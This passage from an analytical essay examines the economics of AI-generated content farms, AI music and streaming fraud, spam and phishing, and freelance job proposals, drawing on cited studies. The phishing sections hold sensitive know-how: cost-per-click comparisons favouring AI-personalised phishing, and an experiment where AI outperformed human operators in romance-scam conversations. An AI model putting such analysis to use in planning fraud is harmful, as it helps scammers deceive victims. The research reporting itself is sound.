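The best available revenue figure comes from a different group of networks, which use ads featuring AI-generated women to lure people to pages full of other ads. According to Digiday's *AI 'girlfriend ads' are fueling a new wave of MFA sites*, these networks received over 2 million visits a month in early 2026, and DoubleVerify estimated that one of them could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If that network earned $200,000 a year and received all of the networks' visits, roughly 24 million a year, it made $8.33 per thousand visits. It probably received only some of them, in which case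 it made more per visit.

The table combines the two figures, and uses $50 for a human-written article, as in the seller's example at the start.

| | AI article | Human article |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.24 | $50 |
| Visits needed to break even | about 270 | 6,000 |
| Profit or loss after 1,000 visits | +$6.09 | −$41.67 |

An article that attracts only 1,000 visits earns less than a person would charge to write it, but more than it costs to generate. The web can therefore fill up with pages that each make a small profit even though hardly anyone wants to read them.

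These sums leave out the cost of getting visitors. The girlfriend networks buy visitors through advertising. If each visit cost one cent, a thousand visits would cost $10, and the networks would lose money even if the articles were free. Cheap writing helps much more when visitors come free from a search engine.

Anyone can buy the software for this business. In 2024 a reporter at 404 Media paid $365.63 for an automated news site that published 53 articles in one day. At $8.33 per thousand visits, the site would need about 44,000 visits to earn that back. The articles were accurate as far as the reporter could tell, but the site plagiarised them from other people's work.

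### How fast the farms are growing

DoubleVerify's figures, reported by Flynn and Fischer (2026) in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, suggest that the number of low-quality AI sites rose more than fivefold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while their traffic quadrupled. Average traffic per site therefore fell by about a fifth.

DoubleVerify sells a product called AI SlopStopper that steers ads away from such sites, so it benefits when advertisers worry about them. Its count would also rise if it got better at finding them. Two academic teams with no product to sell measured something broader. He and Govindan estimated the share of sites that are mostly machine-written. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share of pages with any AI-generated or AI-edited text. Both teams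 used Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web.

| What they counted | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly ad requests from low-quality AI pages (DoubleVerify) | 184 million, January 2026 | 834 million, September 2026 |
| Sites with mostly machine-written text | 2.0%, late 2022 | 20.9%, January to July 2026 |
| Pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text | near zero, before 2022 | about 24%, August 2026 |

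Despite their number, the ad requests may not be worth much. Even if every request in September had led to an ad, at $2 per thousand ads, the pages would have earned $1.7 million that month, and many requests probably went unsold.

The academic counts confirm that AI text is spreading, but they don't measure how much of it is bad. A hair salon's chatbot-written page of opening hours counts the same as AutoBait. The counts do give a baseline growth rate. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of pages with AI text has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, so it was probably around 16% in August 2025 and grew by about half over the following year. If DoubleVerify's fivefold rise is even roughly right, low-quality sites are growing much faster than AI text in general. That supports the growth claim, but it depends on one company's private definition of low quality.

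AI text is also more common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group of sites and 11.6% in the most-linked group, and differences in language, page length and type of web address explain very little of the gap. Links are a rough sign of trust, so the pattern fits the idea that AI spreads fastest among publishers with no reputation to lose. The pattern could also arise because the least-linked sites belong to people like dog walkers and roofers, who can't afford a copywriter.

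DoubleVerify also reported that the rate of fraud and invalid traffic in the campaigns it monitored during 2025 fell by 41% in North America and 45% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (PPC Land, 2026). Both trends can be real, because bots account for much invalid traffic, whereas real people may visit a bad website. Advertisers who pay DoubleVerify to avoid bad sites should also see fewer of them.

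### Buying a reputation

Brown Brothers Media shows how a content farm can start with readers who already trust it. Brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown run the company. In a 2025 press release, the company said it was founded in Singapore in 2020 and published "high-quality content", and that its sites got more than 50 million page views a month, mostly through Google Search and Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles.

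Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated the company for the technology site Futurism in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*. They note that outsiders can't easily verify its traffic, but by their count its sites published many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. They also found plagiarism and invented authors. Former insiders told them that the company had fired a large share of its writers as it took up AI. When the reporters began asking questions, the company deleted large amounts of material.

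The company grew by buying publications people already knew. Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, found that it started with a few brands, several of them the brothers' own, and bought more sites as it automated more of the work. One was *Space Daily*. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, reports that the company made up an engineer and published articles under her name. Another was the vegan magazine *VegOut*, whose founder told Futurism that the new owners turned it into "just another AI-written content website", according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*.

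A struggling publication has little future profit to lose by cheating its readers, so a buyer can get its name cheaply and may be tempted to exploit their trust until it runs out. Suppose a magazine brings in $20,000 a month and spends $18,000 on its staff, so the owner makes $24,000 a year. A buyer replaces the staff with AI for $1,000 a month, and a tenth of the remaining readers leave every month. He still makes about $130,000 in the first year, partly from readers who visit because they trust the old magazine and waste their time on the new one.

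AutoBait's operators also reused abandoned web addresses. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that many of the network's addresses once hosted legitimate sites whose owners had let the registration lapse, and that one was connected to a financial blogger who had died. The old addresses came with existing visitors and a history that made them look respectable.

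### What search engines and ad systems check

Google prohibits what it calls scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages mainly to climb the search results rather than to help readers. The rule, quoted in *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-written commercial pages, applies whether people or software wrote the pages. This seems like the right rule, since it allows a hair salon to use AI to write pages that help readers, but purpose is hard to observe, so Google has to infer it from patterns.

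Google warns that sites breaking its spam rules may rank lower or disappear from its results, and it uses automated systems and user reports to find them. A search engine is much better placed than a reader to find them because it sees whole sites. He and Govindan's method for detecting machine-written sites missed about 15% of them when it judged each site from one page. With 15 pages from each site, it missed about 1.5% and wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites.

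Low false alarm rates matter because most sites are not machine-written. If 5% of sites are machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about one in six of its flags is wrong, even if it catches every machine-written site.

Google researchers have built a system called S-CTS to find the networks behind mass-produced material. Montti (2026), in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, explains that it looks for groups of connected sources instead of judging items one at a time. Semrush, a company that sells search marketing tools, notes that S-CTS is designed for video platforms, not Google's search engine. The researchers set it to let some spam through so that it would rarely punish individual creators who use AI legitimately.

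The policy doesn't always catch large operations early. Bernstein (2026), a consultant, describes the site National Today, which had more than 850,000 AI-generated "local news" pages in Google's index. Google removed the section within days, but only after someone exposed it publicly. Brown Brothers Media did well on Google News until the Futurism investigation. Dupré and Christian report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that Google took no lasting action when they first contacted it, that its treatment of the sites seemed to change after their article came out, and that Brown Brothers then stopped publishing, at least for now. These cases probably make Google look worse than it is, because spam sites that never reach the top of the results don't get written about.

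Late removal is still a weak deterrent. Suppose a farm spends $2,240 on 1,000 articles that each get 10 visits a day. At $8.33 per thousand visits, it earns $83 a day and recovers its costs in 27 days, so Google would have to remove it before then to make it unprofitable. If Google removes the site after three months, the owner has made a good profit and can start again under another name.

Advertisers can check a file called ads.txt, in which many publishers list the companies allowed to sell their ad space. It was designed to stop sellers from passing off someone else's space as a trusted publisher's. Digiday reports that about 100 AI sites have copied such lists to look more like trusted publishers. Even a genuine list only proves who may sell the space, so a low-quality site can have an accurate one.

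Advertisers can also pay a firm like DoubleVerify to keep their ads off bad pages. This is a form of certification, so its value depends on how reliable the certifier is. Adalytics' *"AI" brand safety technology* found big companies' ads on pages with obscene and racist titles, and many of the ads contained code from DoubleVerify or its competitor IAS. The code doesn't prove that the advertisers had asked for those pages to be blocked, but a bank, for example, is unlikely to have wanted its ads there.

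More than half of the marketers in DoubleVerify's *Global Study* (2026) were concerned about their ads appearing beside low-quality AI content. If they mean it, much of the money content farms receive comes from advertisers who would not knowingly pay for those placements.

### Songs that nobody has to hear

Music streaming has a similar problem, though listeners can judge a song much more easily than a page of health tips and can skip it in seconds if they dislike it. The weak point is the play count, because streaming services generally put part of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to plays, but can't easily tell whether a person or a program pressed play.

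Suppose the pool is $1 million and people play songs 200 million times, so each play pays half a cent. If a fraudster then uses automated accounts to play his own songs 2 million times, each play pays 0.495 cents and he collects about $9,900. A musician with 100,000 plays gets $495 instead of $500. She is unlikely to notice, but WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that whatever a fraudster takes from a fixed pool reduces what artists, labels and publishers get.

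AI songs help hide bots that inflate play counts. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. According to the indictment, he had bots play his songs billions of times and collected more than $10 million in royalties. In a 2017 email to himself, he calculated that 1,040 bot accounts, each playing 636 songs a day, would produce about 661,000 plays a day, or $1.2 million a year at half a cent per play.

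Those plays would come to about 6,600 a day per song if spread over 100 songs, which would look odd for an unknown artist, but fewer than seven if spread over 100,000. That many three-minute songs would make 5,000 hours of music, far more than one musician could record. The indictment alleges that Smith got hundreds of thousands of songs from the head of an AI music company. The songs didn't need to be good, because bots were playing them.

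### What happens to AI music on Deezer

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the most detailed figures on AI music. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* reports that Deezer received 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and more than 50,000 a day that November. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the number had reached nearly 90,000 a day by October 2026, and that AI tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days.

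People listen to very little of this music. AI tracks account for 1–3% of Deezer's streams, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% are still fraudulent, genuine listening makes up 0.15–0.45% of all streams. As with CGTrader's 3D models, comparing AI's share of new uploads with its share of all streams exaggerates the gap, because streams are spread over decades of music.

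Deezer excludes AI tracks from its playlists and recommendations, so their low share of streams doesn't prove that listeners dislike them. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people couldn't tell AI music from human music in a test with two AI songs and one real one. Someone guessing at random would get all three right about one time in eight. If the test counted only people who got all three right, the 3% pass rate was below chance, which suggests that the AI songs misled people.

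Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public (2025) that the company had wondered whether AI music was a new niche genre or something young people were switching to. Deezer removed the tracks from its playlists partly to see how many people would seek them out, and found that about 70% of the streams were fraudulent.

AI tracks account for a small part of the fraudulent streaming on Deezer. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), 8% of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent. AI tracks received about 0.5% of all streams that November, so even if 85% of those were fraudulent, they would make up only about a twentieth of the fraudulent streams.

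### Making uploads unprofitable

Deezer labels AI tracks, keeps them out of recommendations and pays no royalties on streams that it identifies as fraudulent. It also plans to add an option before the end of 2026 that lets users hide AI music from search results. In its survey, 45% of streaming users said they would like to do this.

The effect of each measure can be illustrated with a hypothetical uploader whose 1,000 AI tracks get a million plays a year in total, 700,000 from bots and 300,000 from people. The example assumes that Deezer catches every bot, that two thirds of the human plays come from recommendations, and that the 45% who want a filter use it and account for 45% of the remaining plays.

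| Measures in place | Plays that earn royalties | Royalties at half a cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | $5,000 |
| No royalties for bot plays | 300,000 | $1,500 |
| Also no recommendations | 100,000 | $500 |
| Also a filter | 55,000 | $275 |

Withholding royalties reduces the uploader's income the most, but it depends on catching the bots. If Deezer missed half of them, the uploader would keep another $1,750. The table omits labels because they only affect human listeners who look at them, and nobody has published an estimate of how many listeners they put off.

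The example also shows that the 85% figure may partly result from Deezer's own policy. Bots account for 70% of plays before Deezer removes the tracks from its recommendations and 87.5% afterward (700,000 of 800,000), although the number of bot plays hasn't increased.

Uploads kept rising after Deezer began these measures in 2025. This isn't very surprising, since another track costs almost nothing to make and upload, and distributors usually send each track to many services at once, so tracks meant to earn money on a larger service also reach Deezer. In July 2026 the company announced that it would also delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months. Deezer reported about as many daily uploads in October as in June, so the growth may have stopped, or the company may have reused its summer figure.

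Deezer's totals are also hard to reconcile. It says it detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves over 28 million for the first eight months of 2026, or almost 118,000 a day, well above the 90,000 it reports. Perhaps it also scanned older tracks.

Detection costs a platform little because it checks each track only once, however many people play it. Deezer reports that its tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, if 90,000 of each were uploaded in a day, the tool would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. Deezer also licenses the tool to other companies, and Billboard uses it to identify AI tracks in its charts.

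Deezer's tool detects AI-generated songs but not bot listeners. Fraudsters who have bots play human recordings will pass the AI check, so Deezer still has to look for suspicious patterns in the plays.

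## Spam and phishing email

Spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk, usually to sell something. Phishing is email that poses as a trustworthy sender to get money, passwords or access to a computer. A spammer needs at least a few people to respond. Recipients pay nothing for either kind of email, but they have to decide whether to believe it, often in a few seconds.

### What spam earns and what it costs

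Sending one more email costs almost nothing, so a spammer can tolerate a tiny response rate. ICIR, an internet research centre in Berkeley, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the spam sent by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, so that its links led to harmless imitations of the spammers' sites. They altered 347 million emails advertising a pharmacy and recorded 28 attempted purchases, about one per 12.5 million emails.

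At one sale per 12.5 million emails and $50 per sale, a spammer earns $4 per million emails. Suppose 1% of the emails get past the filters and each takes its recipient two seconds to delete. For every sale, recipients then spend about 69 hours deleting spam. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $1,390, about 28 times what the spammer earns.

Before generative AI, Rao and Reiley's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants who used them took in about $200 million worldwide. The true ratio of costs to revenue was probably higher than 100 to 1, because the cost estimate covers only America.

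AI doesn't save a bulk spammer much money on writing. Paying someone $50 for a message sent to a billion addresses costs 5 cents per million emails, about 1% of what those emails earn. Having AI write a separate message for every recipient would cost much more. At OpenAI's March 2023 price, a million 33-word messages cost $90, and would still cost $9 after a 90% price cut. A sensible spammer would have AI write a few hundred versions and send each to many people.

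### Why a scammer might want to look implausible

Some scams take the scammer a lot of work after the first email. In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune, and anyone who replies eventually has to send money to release it. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) found that 51% of such emails catalogued on one website mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although many people associate Nigeria with this scam.

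Herley argues that the scammer wants most people to ignore him. Emailing a million people is nearly free, but corresponding with those who reply takes labour, and the scammer loses money on everyone who replies and later backs out. An absurd story discourages these people from replying, so those who do reply tend to be gullible.

In Herley's model, answering every reply is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

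where *d* is the share of repliers who will eventually pay, *C* is the cost of a conversation, and *G* is what the scammer makes from a victim after that cost. If a victim sends $2,000 and a conversation costs $20, *G* is $1,980, and more than 1% of repliers have to pay.

The table compares a plausible email with an absurd one, using invented numbers.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
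| Replies | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Victims | 60 | 40 |
| Money from victims | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $20 | −$80,000 | $60,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs 10 cents | $119,000 | $79,900 |

If each conversation costs the scammer $20, the absurd email is profitable even though it yields a third fewer victims than the plausible one. The plausible email loses money because only 0.6% of the people who reply to it ever pay.

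Herley counted emails, not replies or profits, so his data don't show that the absurd emails earned more. The data also came from a website that collects scams, which probably receives more of the obvious ones. Herley's explanation doesn't require scammers to have worked it out themselves, since they could have ended up with the same story by copying whichever emails made money.

### When AI answers the replies

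In the last row of the table, AI can carry on the conversation for 10 cents, and the plausible email now earns more than the absurd one. In this example the switch happens once a conversation costs less than about $4.44, so AI needn't be especially cheap to change which email the scammer sends. He also finds 20 more victims, whom the absurd story would have put off.

Cheaper conversations also weaken a defence that Herley liked. Some people reply to scammers just to waste their time, and he calculated that diluting the pool of real victims tenfold could cut the number scammers find a thousandfold. In the example, 3,000 fake replies to the absurd email would wipe out the scammer's profit if each conversation cost him $20, but at 10 cents each they would cost him only $300.

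AI doesn't remove every cost. Herley points out that emptying stolen bank accounts requires recruiting and managing "mules", people who move the money. The scammer pays for this only when he has found a victim, so the cost lowers his gain from each victim but gives him no reason to avoid people who might back out.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI can hold the conversations in romance-baiting, a scam in which the victim slowly builds a relationship with someone who doesn't exist. These scams rely on trafficked or coerced workers, who each manage dozens of conversations at once and spend most of their effort gaining trust. Participants in the experiment trusted the AI more than the human operators, and did what it asked 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the humans. Because an ethical experiment can't ask people for their savings, the result is better evidence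 that AI can gain a victim's trust than that it can get their money.

### How much malicious email AI writes

The best measurement comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

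Researchers ran three AI detectors on spam and on business email compromise, a targeted fraud that typically asks someone senior, such as a chief financial officer, to make a wire transfer. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the researchers counted any of those that a detector flagged as false alarms. They also tested the detectors on AI emails they had generated themselves. According to the most precise detector, AI wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise in April 2025.

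According to the technology news site DIGIT, AI's share of spam rose continually until early 2024, jumped in March 2024 and fluctuated from July, while its share of business email compromise changed much less. The March jump may reflect a few very large spammers switching to AI, since the study counts emails rather than senders.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) provides a baseline from ordinary writing by estimating how much of the text in several kinds of document came from AI. This isn't quite the same measure as the share of emails that AI wrote.

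| Type of writing | AI share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | at least 51% | April 2025 |
| Business email compromise | at least 14% | April 2025 |
| Corporate press releases | up to 24% | late 2024 |
| Financial consumer complaints | about 18% | late 2024 |
| Job postings by small firms | just under 10% | late 2024 |

Spammers seem to have adopted AI much faster than ordinary writers, which fits the growth claim. But fraudsters who target executives adopted it no faster than people complaining about their bank, even though the fraudsters' emails are at least as deceptive as spam. Scale and stakes probably explain this better than hidden quality. A spammer can use hundreds of versions of a message, whereas a fraudster seeking a $50,000 transfer saves almost nothing by having AI write three sentences. AI is also harder to detect in very short emails, so the 14% may be too low.

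The sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught. If AI-written emails get past its filter more often than human ones, AI's share of all malicious email is higher than these figures.

Other estimates are much higher. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI phishing, quotes KnowBe4's claim that 82% of phishing emails use AI. KnowBe4 sells security training, and "use" could mean anything from correcting the grammar to writing the whole message.

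### A field test on 7,700 university staff

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written emails deceive more people. They sent test emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its phishing awareness training. Some staff received a generic email, either a password notice based on earlier training or an AI-written survey invitation. Others received a personalized email based on public information about them, written either by AI or by a senior security researcher who spent seven minutes on each.

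| Email | Delivered | Clicked the link | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, AI-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the personalised AI emails because it divides those clicks by emails sent instead of emails delivered.

AI didn't make the generic email more effective. In Czybik and colleagues' study, personalising emails with AI raised the click rate by about three quarters among staff with public information online. A few hundred of these staff received a generic email as a control, and about 6% of them clicked. The study concludes that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but that comparison is between different groups, because only staff with public information could receive a personalised email and most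 generic emails went to staff without any.

AI-personalized phishing emails worked worst on the people with the most public information, whose click rate was about 6%, hardly higher than for a generic email. Given more material, the AI tended to paraphrase and drift off topic, so the emails contained fewer concrete details about the recipient.

People clicked on the human expert's emails more than twice as often as on the AI's, although with only 99 emails the expert's true click rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%. But the AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or 29 cents per click. At $20 an hour, the seven minutes a human spends on each email cost $2.33, or about $9.60 per click. An attacker would therefore do better with AI unless the attack depends on one particular executive clicking.

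AI did better in a smaller test. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers, who clicked on 54% of those written by AI, 54% of those written by human experts and 12% of ordinary ones. They estimate that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. The volunteers had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they had reason to expect messages from strangers, whereas the university had warned its staff about phishing a week earlier.

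The university test used small open models that were well behind the best AI at the time, so the gap between AI and the expert has probably narrowed. Both studies counted clicks, but many people who click a link never hand over a password or money.

### A flood sent and a flood received

The university had set its spam filter to let the test emails through. Ordinary spammers don't get this exemption, and most of the checking happens before anyone sees a spammer's email.

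Part of that checking ignores the text and relies on sender authentication, a set of standards for confirming where an email came from. Under SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain has published. DMARC links these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails. The checks take a fraction of a second, and good writing does not help a forged email pass them.

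Authentication proves which domain sent an email, but not that the domain's owner is honest. Filters therefore also check signals such as the sender's record, the links in the message and complaints from other recipients. Cloudflare's *Dispelling the Generative AI fear* argues that good prose alone won't get an email past the company's own filter, because the filter examines every part of the message. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this claim, but the reasoning is sound.

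Checking email centrally also takes much less time than having each reader do it. If a million people each take two seconds to delete the same email, they spend about 556 hours in total. An analyst who spends an hour blocking it for everyone saves nearly all of that time.

The amount of spam sent is a poor measure of the amount people receive. If filters stop 99% of 100 million emails, people receive a million. If spammers then double their output and filters improve to 99.5%, people still receive a million. Better filters may even cause the increase, since spammers have to send more to make the same number of sales.

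Central checking works less well against targeted fraud, which may not involve enough emails to attract notice. Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails from their campaign, though they add that the sender names would have given it away once someone spotted the pattern. Conversational attacks, which ask for a reply instead of relying on a link or an attachment, made up 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026).

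AI may also help detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected 97.25% of the phishing emails in a set of 381 emails, with no false alarms. But even if all 381 had been genuine, zero false alarms would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.8%, or one in every 125 real emails, and a filter that discarded that many would be useless to a mail provider.

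The recipient of a targeted email can check it more easily. A finance officer who gets an urgent request from her boss can phone him on a number she already has. A five-minute call costs less than $2 at $20 an hour, and it works however well the email is written. The problem is getting people to call every time, including when the boss seems to be in a hurry.

### Volume, wording and success

AI wrote a much larger share of spam in 2025 than in 2022, but that doesn't mean there was more spam. Amazon's ebook releases grew by roughly the number of AI books, whereas Hao and colleagues' percentages would be the same if spammers had sent no more emails than before and had only switched from writing by hand to using AI. Heiding and colleagues quote an FBI figure that phishing incidents grew by more than 200% between 2019 and 2023, but this isn't good evidence that AI increased the volume either,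 because ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but conveyed about as much urgency. Spammers also seem to use AI to test different versions of a message, as marketers do. Hao told Columbia Engineering that this makes spam harder to detect and potentially more convincing. Shein's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (2025) reports that Hao's co-author Asaf Cidon is less worried, at least while the spam remains text.

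The university test supports Cidon on generic spam, since polished AI writing got no more clicks than an old password scam. AI has probably made cheap attacks more successful because they can now be personal instead of generic, though nobody has measured this outside experiments. Scammers may gain more from AI after the first email, when they no longer need a person to answer victims who write back.

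## Job applications on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com is a website where employers hire remote workers for small jobs such as building a web page. Each applicant sends a price, called a bid, and a short written proposal. Employers use the proposals to decide whom to hire. They also see applicants' ratings, past jobs and countries, but they have almost never worked with any of the applicants before.

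Employers can't inspect a stranger's skill, so they judged it by the proposal. Tailoring a proposal to the job took effort, so it signaled skill, like the diploma in Spence's model. Generative AI removed nearly all of that effort.

### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications they received. The platform gave them its click records, so they could measure the time each worker took between opening a job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of a minute and a half on an 89-word proposal.

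To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal and score each answer 0, 1 or 2, for a final score from 0 to 18. Five questions were about the specific job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four were about general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific answers counted double, but scored zero if the proposal was almost a copy of another by the same worker. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from human readers' scores no more than the readers' scores differed from each other.

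Ninety seconds of writing could be enough to separate good workers from bad ones, because each application was worth little. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that only about 1.4% of applications led to a job. The average winning bid was $108, so an application was worth about $1.53 to a worker, before the cost of doing the job. If his time was worth $20 an hour, ninety seconds cost him about 50 cents, or a third of that.

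Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation, or about three points, improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. Employers valued the job-specific part of the score but, as far as the data show, not general writing quality. This preference was reasonable, because among workers who got the job, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating.

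### After the AI tool

In April 2023 Freelancer.com added a tool that writes a proposal with one click, using the job post and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who used it. The table compares jobs posted before ChatGPT with jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, all proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average tailoring score, site's AI tool | – | 11.9 |
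| Cut in bid worth as much as one standard deviation of tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Higher chance of a five-star finish per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | none |

The fall from $25.67 to $14.85 understates the change, because scores had become more spread out. The value of one extra point fell by almost two thirds, from about $9.20 to $3.30. The last row is based on only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out an effect of more than about half a percentage point.

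AI-written proposals scored more than twice as high as the older human-written ones, but they scored high regardless of who sent them. Workers who spent longer on an AI-written proposal even got slightly lower scores. Yet time spent on a proposal still predicted finishing the job with a five-star rating about as well as it had before ChatGPT. Careful workers were still doing better work, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals.

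The number of applications per job also rose, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after, so employers had more applications to read while learning less from each one.

### A simulated market without the signal

AI may have changed this market in other ways too, for example by making workers more productive or by doing some of the jobs itself. To isolate the loss of the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each worker chooses a bid and an amount of effort to maximise

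chance of getting the job × (bid − cost of doing the job) − *e*² / (2 × exp(*a*))

where *e* is the effort he puts into the proposal and *a* is his ability. The last term is the cost of that effort, which is lower for abler workers. If *a* is 0, going from one unit of effort to two costs an extra 1.50. If *a* is 1, it costs an extra 0.55. When the extra effort raises expected earnings by 1, only the abler worker makes it.

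Galdin and Silbert estimated how a worker's bid and effort affected his chances of being hired, then found the cost and ability that would make his actual choices best for him. They estimated that employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th.

Finally, they simulated the same market with free writing and proposals that reveal nothing.

| | Simulated change |
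|---|---|
| Hiring rate of workers in the top fifth of ability | −19% |
| Hiring rate of workers in the bottom fifth | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5% |
| Jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' surplus (pay minus their costs) | −4% |
| Employers' surplus (value of the work minus its price) | up less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

These changes are simulated and have not been observed. The simulation is also an extreme case, because real employers in 2024 still paid something for tailoring. "Ability" is inferred from bids and time spent writing, and nobody graded the workers' code. Oddly, the model also implies that over a quarter of workers would pay to be hired, probably because it leaves out the value of a good review for getting the next job.

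The simulation's results resemble adverse selection in that able workers with high costs lose the most. Employers hire them 24% less often because these workers can't prove their skill or afford to undercut everyone else. But the model assumes that the same workers keep applying, so it can't show whether good workers would leave the site, as sellers of good cars leave Akerlof's used-car market.

### Why employers barely lose

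Employers in the simulation hire weaker workers but pay them less. The average winning bid falls from $108.02 to $102.68. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers value the ability of a typical hire from the top fifth about $146 more than that of one from the bottom fifth. If four in 100 hires moved from the top group to the bottom one, the average employer would lose ability worth $5.86, which is close to the $5.34 saved on the bid.

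This depends on whether wages can fall. A company that advertises a fixed salary would pay the same for a weaker hire, so it would bear the loss itself.

Total surplus falls by only 1%, partly because less able workers tend to have lower costs and partly because nobody spends time writing proposals. A fall this small is still compatible with a large transfer from more able workers to less able ones.

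Employers can't easily recover the lost information from the rest of the application. Reputation, country and how soon a worker responds explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. The standard deviation of ability is worth about $52 among all workers, and would still be about $51 among workers who share all those traits. Employers in the model value a highly rated worker about $87 more than a newcomer with the same bid and ability, but reputation is a poor guide to the part of ability that proposals used to reveal.

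### Who gained from the tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million proposals for web programming and internet marketing jobs on Freelancer.com over eight months of 2023. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the site's AI tool, so the others served as a control group. They accounted for the release of GPT-4 a month before the tool. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post.

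About 17% of all proposals came from the AI writing tool within five months of its launch. Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 0.43 percentage points. If the whole gain came from proposals written with the tool, each of those was 3.56 points more likely to get a callback, about half the usual rate of 7%. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the effect faded after two months. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers may have learned to recognise AI proposals. The data were too noisy to show whether access led to more jobs.

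Tailoring improved 27% less for the best writers than for the worst. This helps applicants who code well and write badly, but it also reduces the differences in tailoring that employers relied on. Tailoring's link to callbacks weakened by 51%, and its link to job offers by 79%.

An employer hires only one person for each job, so some of the tool users' gains must have come from workers without it. If everyone had the tool, those gains would mostly disappear. The share of jobs that employers filled didn't change, which fits Galdin and Silbert's simulation, where the main effect is on who gets the job.

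Workers submitted more than three quarters of AI proposals within a minute of clicking the button. An extra three and a half minutes of editing was associated with a 0.31 percentage point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average chance of 0.6%. This doesn't prove that editing helps, because workers may simply edit more when they apply for jobs that suit them.

### Cover letters for graduate jobs

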